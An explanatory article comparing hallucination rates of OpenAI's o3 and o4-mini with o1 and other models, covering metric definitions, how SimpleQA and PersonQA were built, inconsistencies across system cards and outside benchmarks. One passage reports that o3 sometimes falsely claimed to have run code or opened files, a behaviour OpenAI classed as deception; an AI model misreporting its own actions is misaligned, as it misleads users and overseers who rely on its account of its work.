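# Hallucination rates of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini: the system card figures against outside measurement and real use

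## The two models and what a hallucination rate counts

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Both are reasoning models, large language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Like other language models, they sometimes present a false or unsupported statement as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. OpenAI published a safety and evaluation report, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), on the same day. In its tests, both models gave false answers more often than o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The copy of the card on OpenAI's safety site is dated 1 March 2024, which must be a mistake, since OpenAI's page announcing the card is dated 16 April 2025.

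OpenAI trained both models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces whatever led to high-scoring attempts. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) reported using about ten times as much computing power for this stage as before, and also using reinforcement learning to teach the models when to use tools. In ChatGPT, they could search the web, run Python code and read uploaded files while working on a single question. o4-mini is the smaller and cheaper model. The launch post also reported that outside experts found o3 made 20 percent fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks. This seems at odds with the system card's hallucination figures, but the results can both be true because a major error in a programming or consulting task isn't necessarily a false factual claim.

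Two older OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, are the points of comparison for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI introduced o1 in late 2024 as its first reasoning model, and o3 later replaced it in ChatGPT's menu. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that answers without first working through a long chain of intermediate steps.

OpenAI has removed both o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT. Its *Model Release Notes* list 13 February 2026 as the withdrawal date for o4-mini and 26 August as the scheduled date for o3, and a note on the launch post now confirms that both are gone. The API, which developers use to send requests to a model from their own software, has a separate schedule. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October as the shutdown date for o4-mini and o1. By mid-November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included either model, while developers could still use o3 until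 11 December. The system card's banner, "no longer in production", was therefore accurate for ChatGPT but premature for the API. Once o3 shuts down in the API too, most outsiders will be unable to rerun the tests behind the published figures.

### Three failures with one name

Authors disagree on what counts as a hallucination. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of definitions from several fields, has a table of more than 300 entries. Some authors use the word for false statements made confidently, others include faulty reasoning, and one pair includes repetitive answers. Three kinds of failure matter for o3 and o4-mini, and each needs a different kind of check.

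The simplest kind of hallucination is a false fact from memory. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's public set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Michio Sugeno, and anyone with the reference answer can quickly mark any other name wrong. Researchers call such a test closed-book when the model has no web search or supplied text.

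A grounded hallucination is a statement in a summary that the source text does not support. If a model summarises a news article about a company and adds the year the company was founded, which the article never mentions, the addition is a grounded hallucination even if the year is correct. A summary that faithfully repeats an article's mistake is not. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a similar distinction between "open-domain" hallucinations (false claims about the world) and "closed-domain" ones (departures from a given context). On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 beat its predecessor by 19 percentage points at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and by 29 points at avoiding closed-domain ones, so the amount of progress on one is a poor guide to the amount on the other. "Closed-domain", which refers to work from a supplied text, is easily confused with "closed-book", which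 means that there is no such text.

A model can also fabricate an action, claiming to have done something it did not do, such as running code or opening a file. To check such a claim, a person needs a log of what the model did or has to know that the action was impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on the successor models, discusses o3's false claims about its actions under "deception", separately from hallucinations. A reader who looks only at figures labelled "hallucination rate" will miss this behaviour.

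### Three ways to divide the wrong answers

Short factual questions make errors simple to count. Wei and colleagues used a language model, called a grader, to compare each answer with a reference answer and mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, if a model names the right goalscorer in a football match and then adds a wrong one, with a remark that it is unsure, the grader should mark the answer incorrect.

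C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers, and A the number of abstentions, where the model declined to answer. Researchers calculate a hallucination rate by dividing W by one of three totals.

- W/(C+W+A) is the wrong-answer rate, the share of all questions that drew a wrong answer.
- W/(C+W) is the error rate among attempts. It leaves out the abstentions.
- W/(W+A) leaves out the correct answers instead. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, the rest being those on which it declined to answer.

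The choice can reverse a ranking. Take two invented models, one cautious and one bold, and give each the same 100 questions.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (C) | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong (W) | 20 | 36 |
| Abstained (A) | 60 | 4 |
| W/(C+W+A) | 20% | 36% |
| W/(C+W) | 50% | 37.5% |
| W/(W+A) | 25% | 90% |

The cautious model has the lower wrong-answer rate, but half of the answers it gives are false, compared with three-eighths for the bold model. W/(W+A) also favors the cautious model, by a much wider margin. The wrong-answer rate equals coverage, the share of questions a model tries to answer, multiplied by the error rate among attempts: 0.40 × 50% = 20% for the cautious model and 0.96 × 37.5% = 36% for the bold one. For this reason, *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which reports both rates, warns against reading accuracy on answered questions without coverage.

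To decide whether to believe a given answer, a user needs the error rate among attempts. The wrong-answer rate is better for estimating how many false answers a model will give per hundred questions. W/(W+A) measures a model's tendency to guess, and it is easy to misread. A model that gets 90 questions right, gets 10 wrong and never abstains has a W/(W+A) of 100%, although it makes half as many errors as the cautious model in the table. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose this measure for *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 hard questions, because they wanted to know how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer. They added partly correct answers to the denominator. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

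The three formulas can rank two models in different orders only if the models differ in how much they know as well as in how often they abstain. If two models get equally many questions right, the one that abstains more has the lower rate on all three. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched the reference description on 38.80% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B abstained more often, so its hallucination rate was 30.00%, against 58.67% for Gemma-2-9B. o3 and o1 are harder to compare because o3 also gave more correct answers, and the size of the gap between them depends on the formula. Frequent abstention can also make a model less useful, and a model that declined every question would be useless despite a wrong-answer rate of zero. GPT-5-Mini declined to answer 49.67% of the *KGHaluBench* questions.

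Papers define "hallucination rate" differently. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), it is the share of all questions answered wrongly, W/(C+W+A). In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of AI memory in personal healthcare, it is wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly, W/(W+A). The o3 system card gives no formula and describes the metric only as "checking how often the model hallucinated", but its figures fit the first definition. The same hallucination rate in two of these documents may therefore describe quite different behaviour.

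### Counting claims or counting answers

Long answers don't fit the categories of correct, wrong and abstained, since one answer may contain nine true statements and a false one. Wei and colleagues kept to short questions partly to avoid this difficulty, and they left open whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones. Researchers score a long answer by splitting it into factual claims and checking each one. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are false, and the response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim of a stated severity.

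If a model writes ten answers of ten claims each and five of the hundred claims are false, the claim-level rate is 5%. The response-level rate, which is the share of answers containing at least one false claim, could be anywhere from 10%, if all five errors are in one answer, to 50%, if each is in a different answer. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being false, the expected response-level rate would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Longer answers therefore raise the response-level rate even when the claim-level rate stays the same. Padding answers with safe, obvious claims can also lower the claim-level rate without removing any errors.

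The claim-level and response-level rates are also hard to compare because they can cover errors of different severity. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI counted both minor and major errors at the claim level but only major ones at the response level. On prompts that resemble real ChatGPT use, OpenAI found errors in 12.7% of o3's claims and at least one major error in 22.0% of its responses. The response-level rate is closer to what a user experiences, since one serious falsehood can undermine an otherwise accurate response. For someone about to rely on a single sentence, the claim-level rate is more useful.

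### Tests written to provoke errors

OpenAI describes the o3 system card's two question sets, SimpleQA and the unpublished PersonQA, as evaluations that "aim to elicit hallucinations". The method for SimpleQA is public. The question writers checked four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. The filter did not include o3, but Wei and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models also struggled with the remaining questions, so the difficulty is not specific to GPT-4.

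A hypothetical example shows the effect of such a filter. Suppose people ask a model 1,000 factual questions, and it answers 900 easy ones correctly but misses half of the other 100. Its wrong-answer rate in use is 5%, but a test made only of the hard questions would give the same model a rate of 50%. Converting the test rate to the everyday rate would require knowing what share of everyday questions are hard, which the test doesn't measure.

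OpenAI makes this kind of correction elsewhere in the same system card, for its test of gender stereotypes. It chose prompts that it considered ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the measured bias by ten to estimate the bias in typical use. It makes no such adjustment to the hallucination figures. In a later report on mental-health conversations, OpenAI wrote of its deliberately hard test sets that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic", meaning the real conversations people have with ChatGPT. By April 2026, when the GPT-5.5 system card came out, OpenAI was separately estimating rates of disallowed content on a sample built to resemble such traffic. These last two examples concern harmful content rather than factual errors, but the same reasoning applies.

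Samples of real conversations can also be unrepresentative. OpenAI measured GPT-4's open-domain hallucinations on real-world data that someone had already flagged as not factual, and its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 includes a hallucination test on cases flagged by users. Flagged cases can show whether a new model repeats known mistakes. But they overstate how common mistakes are, because they were chosen after someone reported a mistake, and they leave out falsehoods that no one noticed.

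A hallucination test can make a model look worse or better than it is in use. A closed-book test removes the web search that o3 and o4-mini had in ChatGPT, which may make them look worse. Short questions about awards and dates don't prompt a model to claim that it ran code, so a model that fabricates actions can look better on them than it is. Rankings are somewhat safer than absolute rates because the models answer the same questions, but even a ranking may not hold for other kinds of request. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, says that a model can have a lower headline hallucination rate and still be unreliable on some kinds of factual query, since its answers may change with the wording of the question.

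The rates OpenAI disclosed in April 2025 thus measured how often o3 and o4-mini gave wrong answers to hard, short questions, while users were asking them for long answers, summaries, code and web research. Did those rates predict how much the two models fabricated on those tasks?

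## The figures in OpenAI's system card

The system card covers hallucinations in about half a page. OpenAI tested o3, o4-mini and o1 on SimpleQA and PersonQA, and reported each model's accuracy (the share of questions it answered correctly) and hallucination rate on each test.

| Test | Measure | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
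| PersonQA | Accuracy | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The headlines of April 2025 came from the bottom row of the table, which shows that o3 gave false answers on PersonQA about twice as often as o1, and o4-mini three times as often. On SimpleQA, o3's hallucination rate was only 7 percentage points higher than o1's. o3 also had the highest accuracy on both tests, so it gave more right answers than o1 as well as more wrong ones.

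Anyone who wrote about the card in its first days had only the results for PersonQA, the test on which o3 compared worst with o1. On 21 April 2025, five days after the release, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the hallucination section on his blog, and neither the text nor the table he quoted mentions SimpleQA. OpenAI must have added the SimpleQA rows later. The PDF still has its original date of 16 April 2025, and the hallucination section has no note about the change in either the PDF or OpenAI's web copy.

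OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than o1 and o3 on PersonQA because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes a larger number of both accurate and inaccurate claims. OpenAI called this effect minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA, and added that finding the cause would take more research.

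### How OpenAI built the two tests

Wei and colleagues had two human annotators answer each SimpleQA question independently. The first wrote the question and its answer, with a link to a supporting web page, and the second answered without seeing the first answer. The question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two websites. Each question also needed a single answer that would not change over time and that someone could have found by the end of 2023. For example, an annotator could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people.

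To estimate how many faulty questions remained, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 from the set to a third annotator. The grader marked 56 of the annotator's answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and attributed 28 to the grader or to slips by the annotator, and the other 28 to the questions themselves. They concluded that about 3% of the set was faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, and for others, such as the date Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, reputable sources disagreed. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google were more critical in *SimpleQA Verified*. They reported incorrect reference answers, a skewed mix of topics and redundant questions, and built a cleaned-up set of 1,000. Faulty questions inflate every model's wrong-answer rate, however. If the 3% estimate is right, they could account for at most 3 points of the 7-point gap between o3 and o1.

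Much less is public about PersonQA. In the April card, OpenAI described it as "a dataset of questions and publicly available facts about people". OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives a little more detail. In February 2025, OpenAI used PersonQA to test deep research, a tool for long web searches built on an early version of o3. According to that card, the questions cover 18 categories of facts, including one about a well-known person's children. Some reference answers were out of date, so the tool sometimes correctly listed more children than the reference answer did, and the scoring counted this as a hallucination. Outdated answers are probably less of a problem for a model working from memory, since its knowledge is also somewhat out of date.

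The April figures are almost certainly closed-book results, meaning that the models could not search the web during these tests, although the card's hallucination section does not state whether they could. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, describes both tests as run without browsing. The deep research tool, which could search the web, had an accuracy of 0.86 on PersonQA, far above o3's 0.59.

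### Answering more often and erring more often

o3 could have given more false answers than o1 because it attempted more questions, or because it was wrong more often when it tried. The card does not include abstention rates, but a reader can work them out by subtracting the accuracy and the hallucination rate from one. On PersonQA, o1 got 47% right and 16% wrong, which leaves 37% that it declined to answer. The error rate among attempts is then 16/(47 + 16), or about 25%.

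| Test | Model | Abstained | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o3 | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 16% | 57% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 37% | 25% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 1% | 80% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 9% | 48% |

Rounding in the published figures can move these values by about a point.

The calculation assumes that every answer is correct, wrong or an abstention, so that the three shares add up to one. This assumption is safe for SimpleQA, where Wei and colleagues reported that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, and did not attempt 1.0%. The September 2024 *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) gave GPT-4o an accuracy of 0.38 and a hallucination rate of 0.61 on the same test, so the hallucination rate there must be the share of all questions answered wrongly. OpenAI's gpt-oss card also defined it this way: "did the model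 answer the question incorrectly".

The assumption is less reliable for PersonQA, because OpenAI has not published all three shares. An answer about someone's children may be partly right, leaving out one child or inventing one, and OpenAI has not explained how it scores such answers. If it counts them separately, the 8%, 16% and 37% in the table include them as well as the abstentions.

The table supports OpenAI's remark that o3 makes more claims. o3 attempted 92% of the PersonQA questions, while o1 attempted only 63%. With o1's error rate of 25.4% among attempted questions, o3 would have answered about 23% of all questions wrongly (0.92 × 25.4%), 7 points more than o1's 16%. The remaining 10 points or so, up to the 33% that OpenAI reported, come from o3's higher error rate among attempts.

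This split depends on the order of the steps. Raising the error rate first, with attempts held at 63%, attributes about 7 points to the higher error rate and about 10 to the additional attempts. Both changes contributed, neither much more than the other.

The higher error rate doesn't show that o3 knew less than o1, because o3 may have attempted harder questions that o1 declined. Suppose that both models face the same 100 questions. o1 gets 47 right and 16 wrong and declines 37. o3 does equally well on the 63 questions that o1 attempted, then tries 29 of the 37 that o1 declined, getting 12 right and 17 wrong. Its totals are then 59 right and 33 wrong, as in the card. Its error rate among attempts is 36%, compared with 25% for o1, because the additional questions were harder.

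The same totals are also consistent with a real loss of knowledge. o3 might have got 10 of the 47 questions that o1 answered correctly wrong, and correctly answered 22 that o1 did not. Only results for individual questions could distinguish the two cases, and OpenAI has not published them.

Even on the more favourable reading, o3 gives 12 more right answers than o1 per hundred PersonQA questions, but also 17 more wrong ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest scoring a right answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −p, with p chosen to suit the use. Per hundred questions, o3 then scores 59 − 33p and o1 scores 47 − 16p, so o1 scores higher when p exceeds 12/17, or about 0.7. o1 was therefore the better model for someone checking a biography for publication, where a false statement does more harm than a true one does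 good, while o3 was better for someone brainstorming pub-quiz answers. On SimpleQA, o1 is ahead once p exceeds about 0.3. o4-mini scores below o1 on both tests whatever the value of p, since it gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones.

OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini, that smaller models know less and so hallucinate more, is incomplete. The previous small reasoning model, o3-mini, knew even less but hallucinated less often than the much more knowledgeable o1. The *o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o3-mini got 21.7% of the PersonQA questions right and 14.8% wrong, so it must have declined more than 60%. o4-mini got 36% right and 48% wrong. It attempted 84% of the questions, compared with 36.5% for o3-mini, and about 70% of the additional attempts were wrong. A small model gives many false answers if it knows little and answers anyway, and OpenAI researchers have since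 argued that training and evaluation reward this kind of guessing.

The comparison with o3-mini uses figures from two cards published ten weeks apart, and OpenAI may have changed the test in between. Still, o3-mini was o4-mini's natural predecessor, and the April table compares o4-mini only with two larger models. A reader who saw only that table could easily have attributed all of o4-mini's result to its size.

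### What the card left out

OpenAI did not include the PersonQA questions or say how many there are. Willison noted in April 2025 that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun it, check its reference answers or judge how obscure the people in it are. A false answer about a head of state's birthplace would be more worrying than one about a minor academic's, and a rate of 0.33 could reflect either kind of error.

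The table also has no error margins, although OpenAI described how it calculated 95% confidence intervals for the dangerous-capability tests in the same card. Readers can estimate the margins for SimpleQA from its public total of 4,326 questions. The choice of questions could shift each model's rate by about 1.5 points either way, and the difference between two models by about 2 points. The 7-point gap between o3 and o1 is well outside that range.

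For PersonQA, the margin of error depends on the number of questions, which is unknown. With 100 questions, the margin on the difference between o3 and o1 would be about 12 points, and with 1,000 it would be under 4. The difference is 17 points, so even 50 questions would be just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The missing margins matter more for smaller differences, such as those between figures in different OpenAI system cards.

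The o3 and o4-mini card also has no test of longer answers. OpenAI had included one in the September 2024 card for the first o1 models, in which models wrote biographies and similar texts and OpenAI checked the facts against Wikipedia. On that test, o1-preview, the early version of o1, had a much smaller advantage over GPT-4o than on the short questions of SimpleQA. Its wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA was 0.44, against 0.61 for GPT-4o, but in the longer texts it averaged 0.78 incorrect statements per answer, against 0.82 for GPT-4o.

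In the same card, OpenAI reported "anecdotal feedback" that o1-preview and o1-mini tended to hallucinate more than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the opposite of what its tests showed. It added that o1-preview's more detailed answers could make it more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields, which might lead people to trust its hallucinations more. So seven months before it released o3, OpenAI had some reason to doubt that its question sets matched people's experience of a reasoning model. The hallucination section of the April card has no comparable warning.

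Finally, the April table has no row for GPT-4o, the model that many ChatGPT users knew best. OpenAI's other system cards do cover it, but they give conflicting figures for GPT-4o and several other models.

### The same models in OpenAI's other cards

OpenAI reported PersonQA results in at least five system cards between January and August 2025. One of them, the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), introduces a large model without the long reasoning stage. The table below gives the accuracy and hallucination rate, both in percent, of the models relevant to the April comparison.

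| Card | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, 31 January | – | – | 28.4 / 52.4 | – |
| Deep research, 25 February | 55 / 20 | 50 / 30 | – | – |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February | 55 / 20 | 28 / 52 | – | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April | 47 / 16 | – | – | 36 / 48 |
| gpt-oss, 5 August | – | – | – | 35.6 / 36.1 |

GPT-4o's hallucination rate on PersonQA is 30% in one system card and 52% in another published two days later. The later card's PersonQA figures for GPT-4o match, after rounding, those for GPT-4o-mini in the January card, so OpenAI probably copied the smaller model's results into the wrong column. The January card is also confusing, because OpenAI named the model GPT-4o in the text and GPT-4o-mini in the table. But the worse PersonQA results fit GPT-4o-mini better, since it also did far worse than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, with an accuracy of 9% against 38%.

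If GPT-4o's rate was 30%, then o3, at 33%, gave slightly more false answers but also more correct ones, and the two models got almost the same share of their attempted answers wrong. If GPT-4o's rate was 52%, o3 was a large improvement. The 30% figure is more likely, and it suggests that o3 had lost most of o1's advantage over GPT-4o on this test.

o1's own figures also changed. In both February cards it got 55% of the questions right and 20% wrong, but in April it got 47% right and 16% wrong. Its implied abstentions rose from 25% to 37%, while its error rate among attempts stayed at about 26%. For o4-mini, accuracy hardly moved between April and August, but the hallucination rate fell from 48% to 36%. The share of questions it got neither right nor wrong grew from 16% to 28%.

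OpenAI warned in the April card that its values for live models such as o1 came from their latest versions and might differ from those published at launch, so a new version of o1 could explain the change. New reference answers could also explain it, since OpenAI had written in February that future versions of PersonQA would need more careful checking or a different way of scoring.

The SimpleQA results point weakly towards a change in the PersonQA test. OpenAI's launch post *Introducing GPT-4.5* gives o1 an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 44% on SimpleQA, the same figures as the April card. If o1 had become more cautious by April, it would probably have declined more SimpleQA questions too, though OpenAI may have reused the old figures. Similarly, o4-mini still attempted 98% of the SimpleQA questions in August, according to OpenAI, even though its implied abstentions on PersonQA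 had nearly doubled.

These changes weaken the headline comparison, but o3 still hallucinated more often than o1 on either baseline. Against o1's February result, o3's hallucination rate on PersonQA is 13 points higher instead of 17, an increase of about two-thirds instead of a doubling. o3's gain in correct answers also shrinks, from 12 points to 4. On the February baseline, o3's additional attempts produced about three more wrong answers for every additional right one, so OpenAI's description of "more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate" looks generous. The April table is still the better basis for comparing the models, since OpenAI presumably used one version of the test for all three.

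o4-mini's position is less stable. In April its hallucination rate on PersonQA was 15 points above o3's. Its August rate is only 3 points above o3's April rate, and no August figure for o3 on PersonQA exists to settle the matter.

The ranking of o3 and o1 on SimpleQA is in doubt. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported an accuracy of 0.54 and a hallucination rate of 0.46 for o3, both five points better than in April. o4-mini also improved, to 0.24 and 0.75. GPT-4o scored 0.44 and 0.52, compared with the 0.38 and 0.61 OpenAI reported in September 2024. o3's new hallucination rate is 2 points above o1's April rate of 0.44, and its error rate among attempted questions is slightly lower, at 46% against 48%. The GPT-5 card's SimpleQA table omits o1, so these comparisons use results from different months. But o3's score changed by five points on a public test with fixed questions, which is nearly as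 much as the seven-point gap between o3 and o1 in April.

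## Outside tests of short answers, and why the models guessed

Haas and colleagues at Google ran o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o on SimpleQA, and their results are much closer to the figures OpenAI published first than to the better ones in its August 2025 card. They scored each model on the original 4,326 questions and on SimpleQA Verified, their cleaned-up set of 1,000. They used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For a model that attempts almost everything, the two shares are nearly equal, so F1 is close to plain accuracy. The table compares the results on the original questions, in percent.

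| Model | OpenAI's first published accuracy | OpenAI's August 2025 accuracy | Google's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49 | 54 | 50.0 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 24 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 44 | 38.4 |

All three models gained between 4 and 6 points in OpenAI's August card. Three quite different models are unlikely to improve by such similar amounts, so OpenAI probably changed the test, perhaps the grader or the wording of the prompt. If it did, o3's August score can't be compared with o1's April score, and the April table is the fairer comparison. Google's agreement with the earlier figures doesn't prove that OpenAI changed the test, because Haas and colleagues used their own grading instructions, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader.

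### The cleaned-up questions

To build SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues first removed questions that shared a source page or closely resembled one another. For example, the original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They then balanced the topics and answer types, corrected or dropped questions on which sources conflicted, and set a margin of error for many numerical answers. If the reference figure is 8,282 volunteers, an answer of 8,333 now counts as correct.

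The models answered from memory. Haas and colleagues published accuracy and the share of questions attempted, and subtracting accuracy from the share attempted gives the wrong-answer rate. They did not test o1. The table includes three later or rival models for comparison, and all figures are in percent.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 48 |
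| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 46 |

o3 and o4-mini come out in the same order as in the system card and at similar levels, even though a competitor chose the questions. Google does have an interest in the result, since its own Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. But the questions and the code are public, so anyone can check the scores.

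o3's 17-point lead over GPT-4o in F1 score on the new questions is probably too large. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This put GPT-4o at a disadvantage against o3, which was not used to select questions. GPT-4o's F1 score was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, while o3's was 1.9 points higher. o3's lead of 11.6 points on the original questions is a better guide.

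Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third of the questions, so it gave far fewer false answers per hundred questions than o3. But the answers it did give were wrong at almost the same rate as o3's.

### Tests that call for an abstention

SimpleQA questions all have answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. In one, the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers, most of them at Meta, also took mathematics and science problems from well-known tests and deleted the information needed to solve them.

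Their main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. They counted an answer as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. A small language model judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested o1 and GPT-4o but neither o3 nor o4-mini. GPT-4o was one of the two best models on average, and o1 beat it only on some sets of questions with false premises. The recall of 0.44 for o3 comes from OpenAI's own run of the test, reported in the GPT-5 system card. It means that o3 gave a definite answer to more than half of the questions that called for none. Its successor, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking, scored 0.53. OpenAI published no figure there for o1 or o4-mini, so its results can't be used to tell whether o3 was worse than o1. The recall figure is also not a closed-book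 error rate, because noticing that a question lacks a detail is a different skill from noticing that one has forgotten a date.

The developer Lech Mazur maintains a leaderboard that covers both generations of OpenAI's models. He asks models questions about a supplied text that does not contain the answers, and he calls it confabulation when a model answers anyway. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, a blog post published a few days after OpenAI launched o3-pro, reports that the newer models on the leaderboard declined less often and confabulated more, a trend similar to that in OpenAI's tests. Almost all OpenAI models also declined less and confabulated more than the latest Gemini and Claude models. Mazur keeps only questions on which at least one model confabulated, and he warns that his percentages don't represent a typical rate. The leaderboard supports the direction of OpenAI's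 comparison with o1, but its task does not depend on the model's memory.

In the fourth test, AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues at the company Artificial Analysis told each model before every question that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. SimpleQA has no such instruction. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss scores for o3, o4-mini, o1 or GPT-4o in the text of their paper. But GPT-5, o3's successor, had a hallucination rate of 81%, so the instruction did not stop it from guessing. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer questions right than GPT-5 but had the best overall score because it gave fewer wrong answers. GPT-5 wrote the questions, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge could favour its own family of models.

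### A formula that puts o3 last

Applying W/(W+A), the measure behind the AA-Omniscience rates, to the system card's figures changes the picture.

| Test | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | 80% | 75% | 30% |
| SimpleQA | 100% | 99% | 83% |

On PersonQA, o3 failed to answer 41% of questions correctly and gave false answers to 33%, so it answered falsely in about 80% of the cases where it lacked the right answer. For o4-mini, the figures were 64% and 48%, which gives 75%. o4-mini gave more false answers overall because it lacked the right answer more often, even though it declined slightly more often than o3 in those cases.

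The ranking of the two new models on this measure may not hold. If PersonQA has fewer than about 850 questions, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. o4-mini's rate would also be only 56% using its figures from the August gpt-oss card. Both models differ from o1 by far too much for either problem to affect that comparison much.

The SimpleQA row helps to explain why OpenAI saw only a minor effect on that test. When o1 didn't get a SimpleQA question right, it gave a wrong answer 83% of the time rather than declining to answer, so o3 had little room to guess more. On PersonQA, the figure for o1 was only 30%. Because o1 guessed much less often about people than about other facts, a single guessing rate would not describe its behavior on either test.

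### Why guessing pays

In September 2025, five months after releasing o3, OpenAI offered an explanation for such behaviour. OpenAI's paper *Why language models hallucinate* compares a language model to a student taking an exam. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the student has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

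p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

On such an exam, a guess has an expected score above zero unless it is certain to be wrong, so the student should always guess. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1-in-365 chance of being right with a random date, which is still better than leaving a blank. The researchers looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

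The paper's remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model that maximises its score will therefore answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold.

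For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. Jackson and colleagues' overall score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

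o1 outscores o3 when the penalty exceeds about 0.7 points on PersonQA or 0.3 on SimpleQA. These penalties correspond to thresholds of about 41% and 22%, so o1 is ahead on both tests at a threshold of 50%.

### Where the wrong guesses come from

The paper also explains why a model that guesses can produce a plausible wrong answer. Language models first learn by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if the text mentions it often enough.

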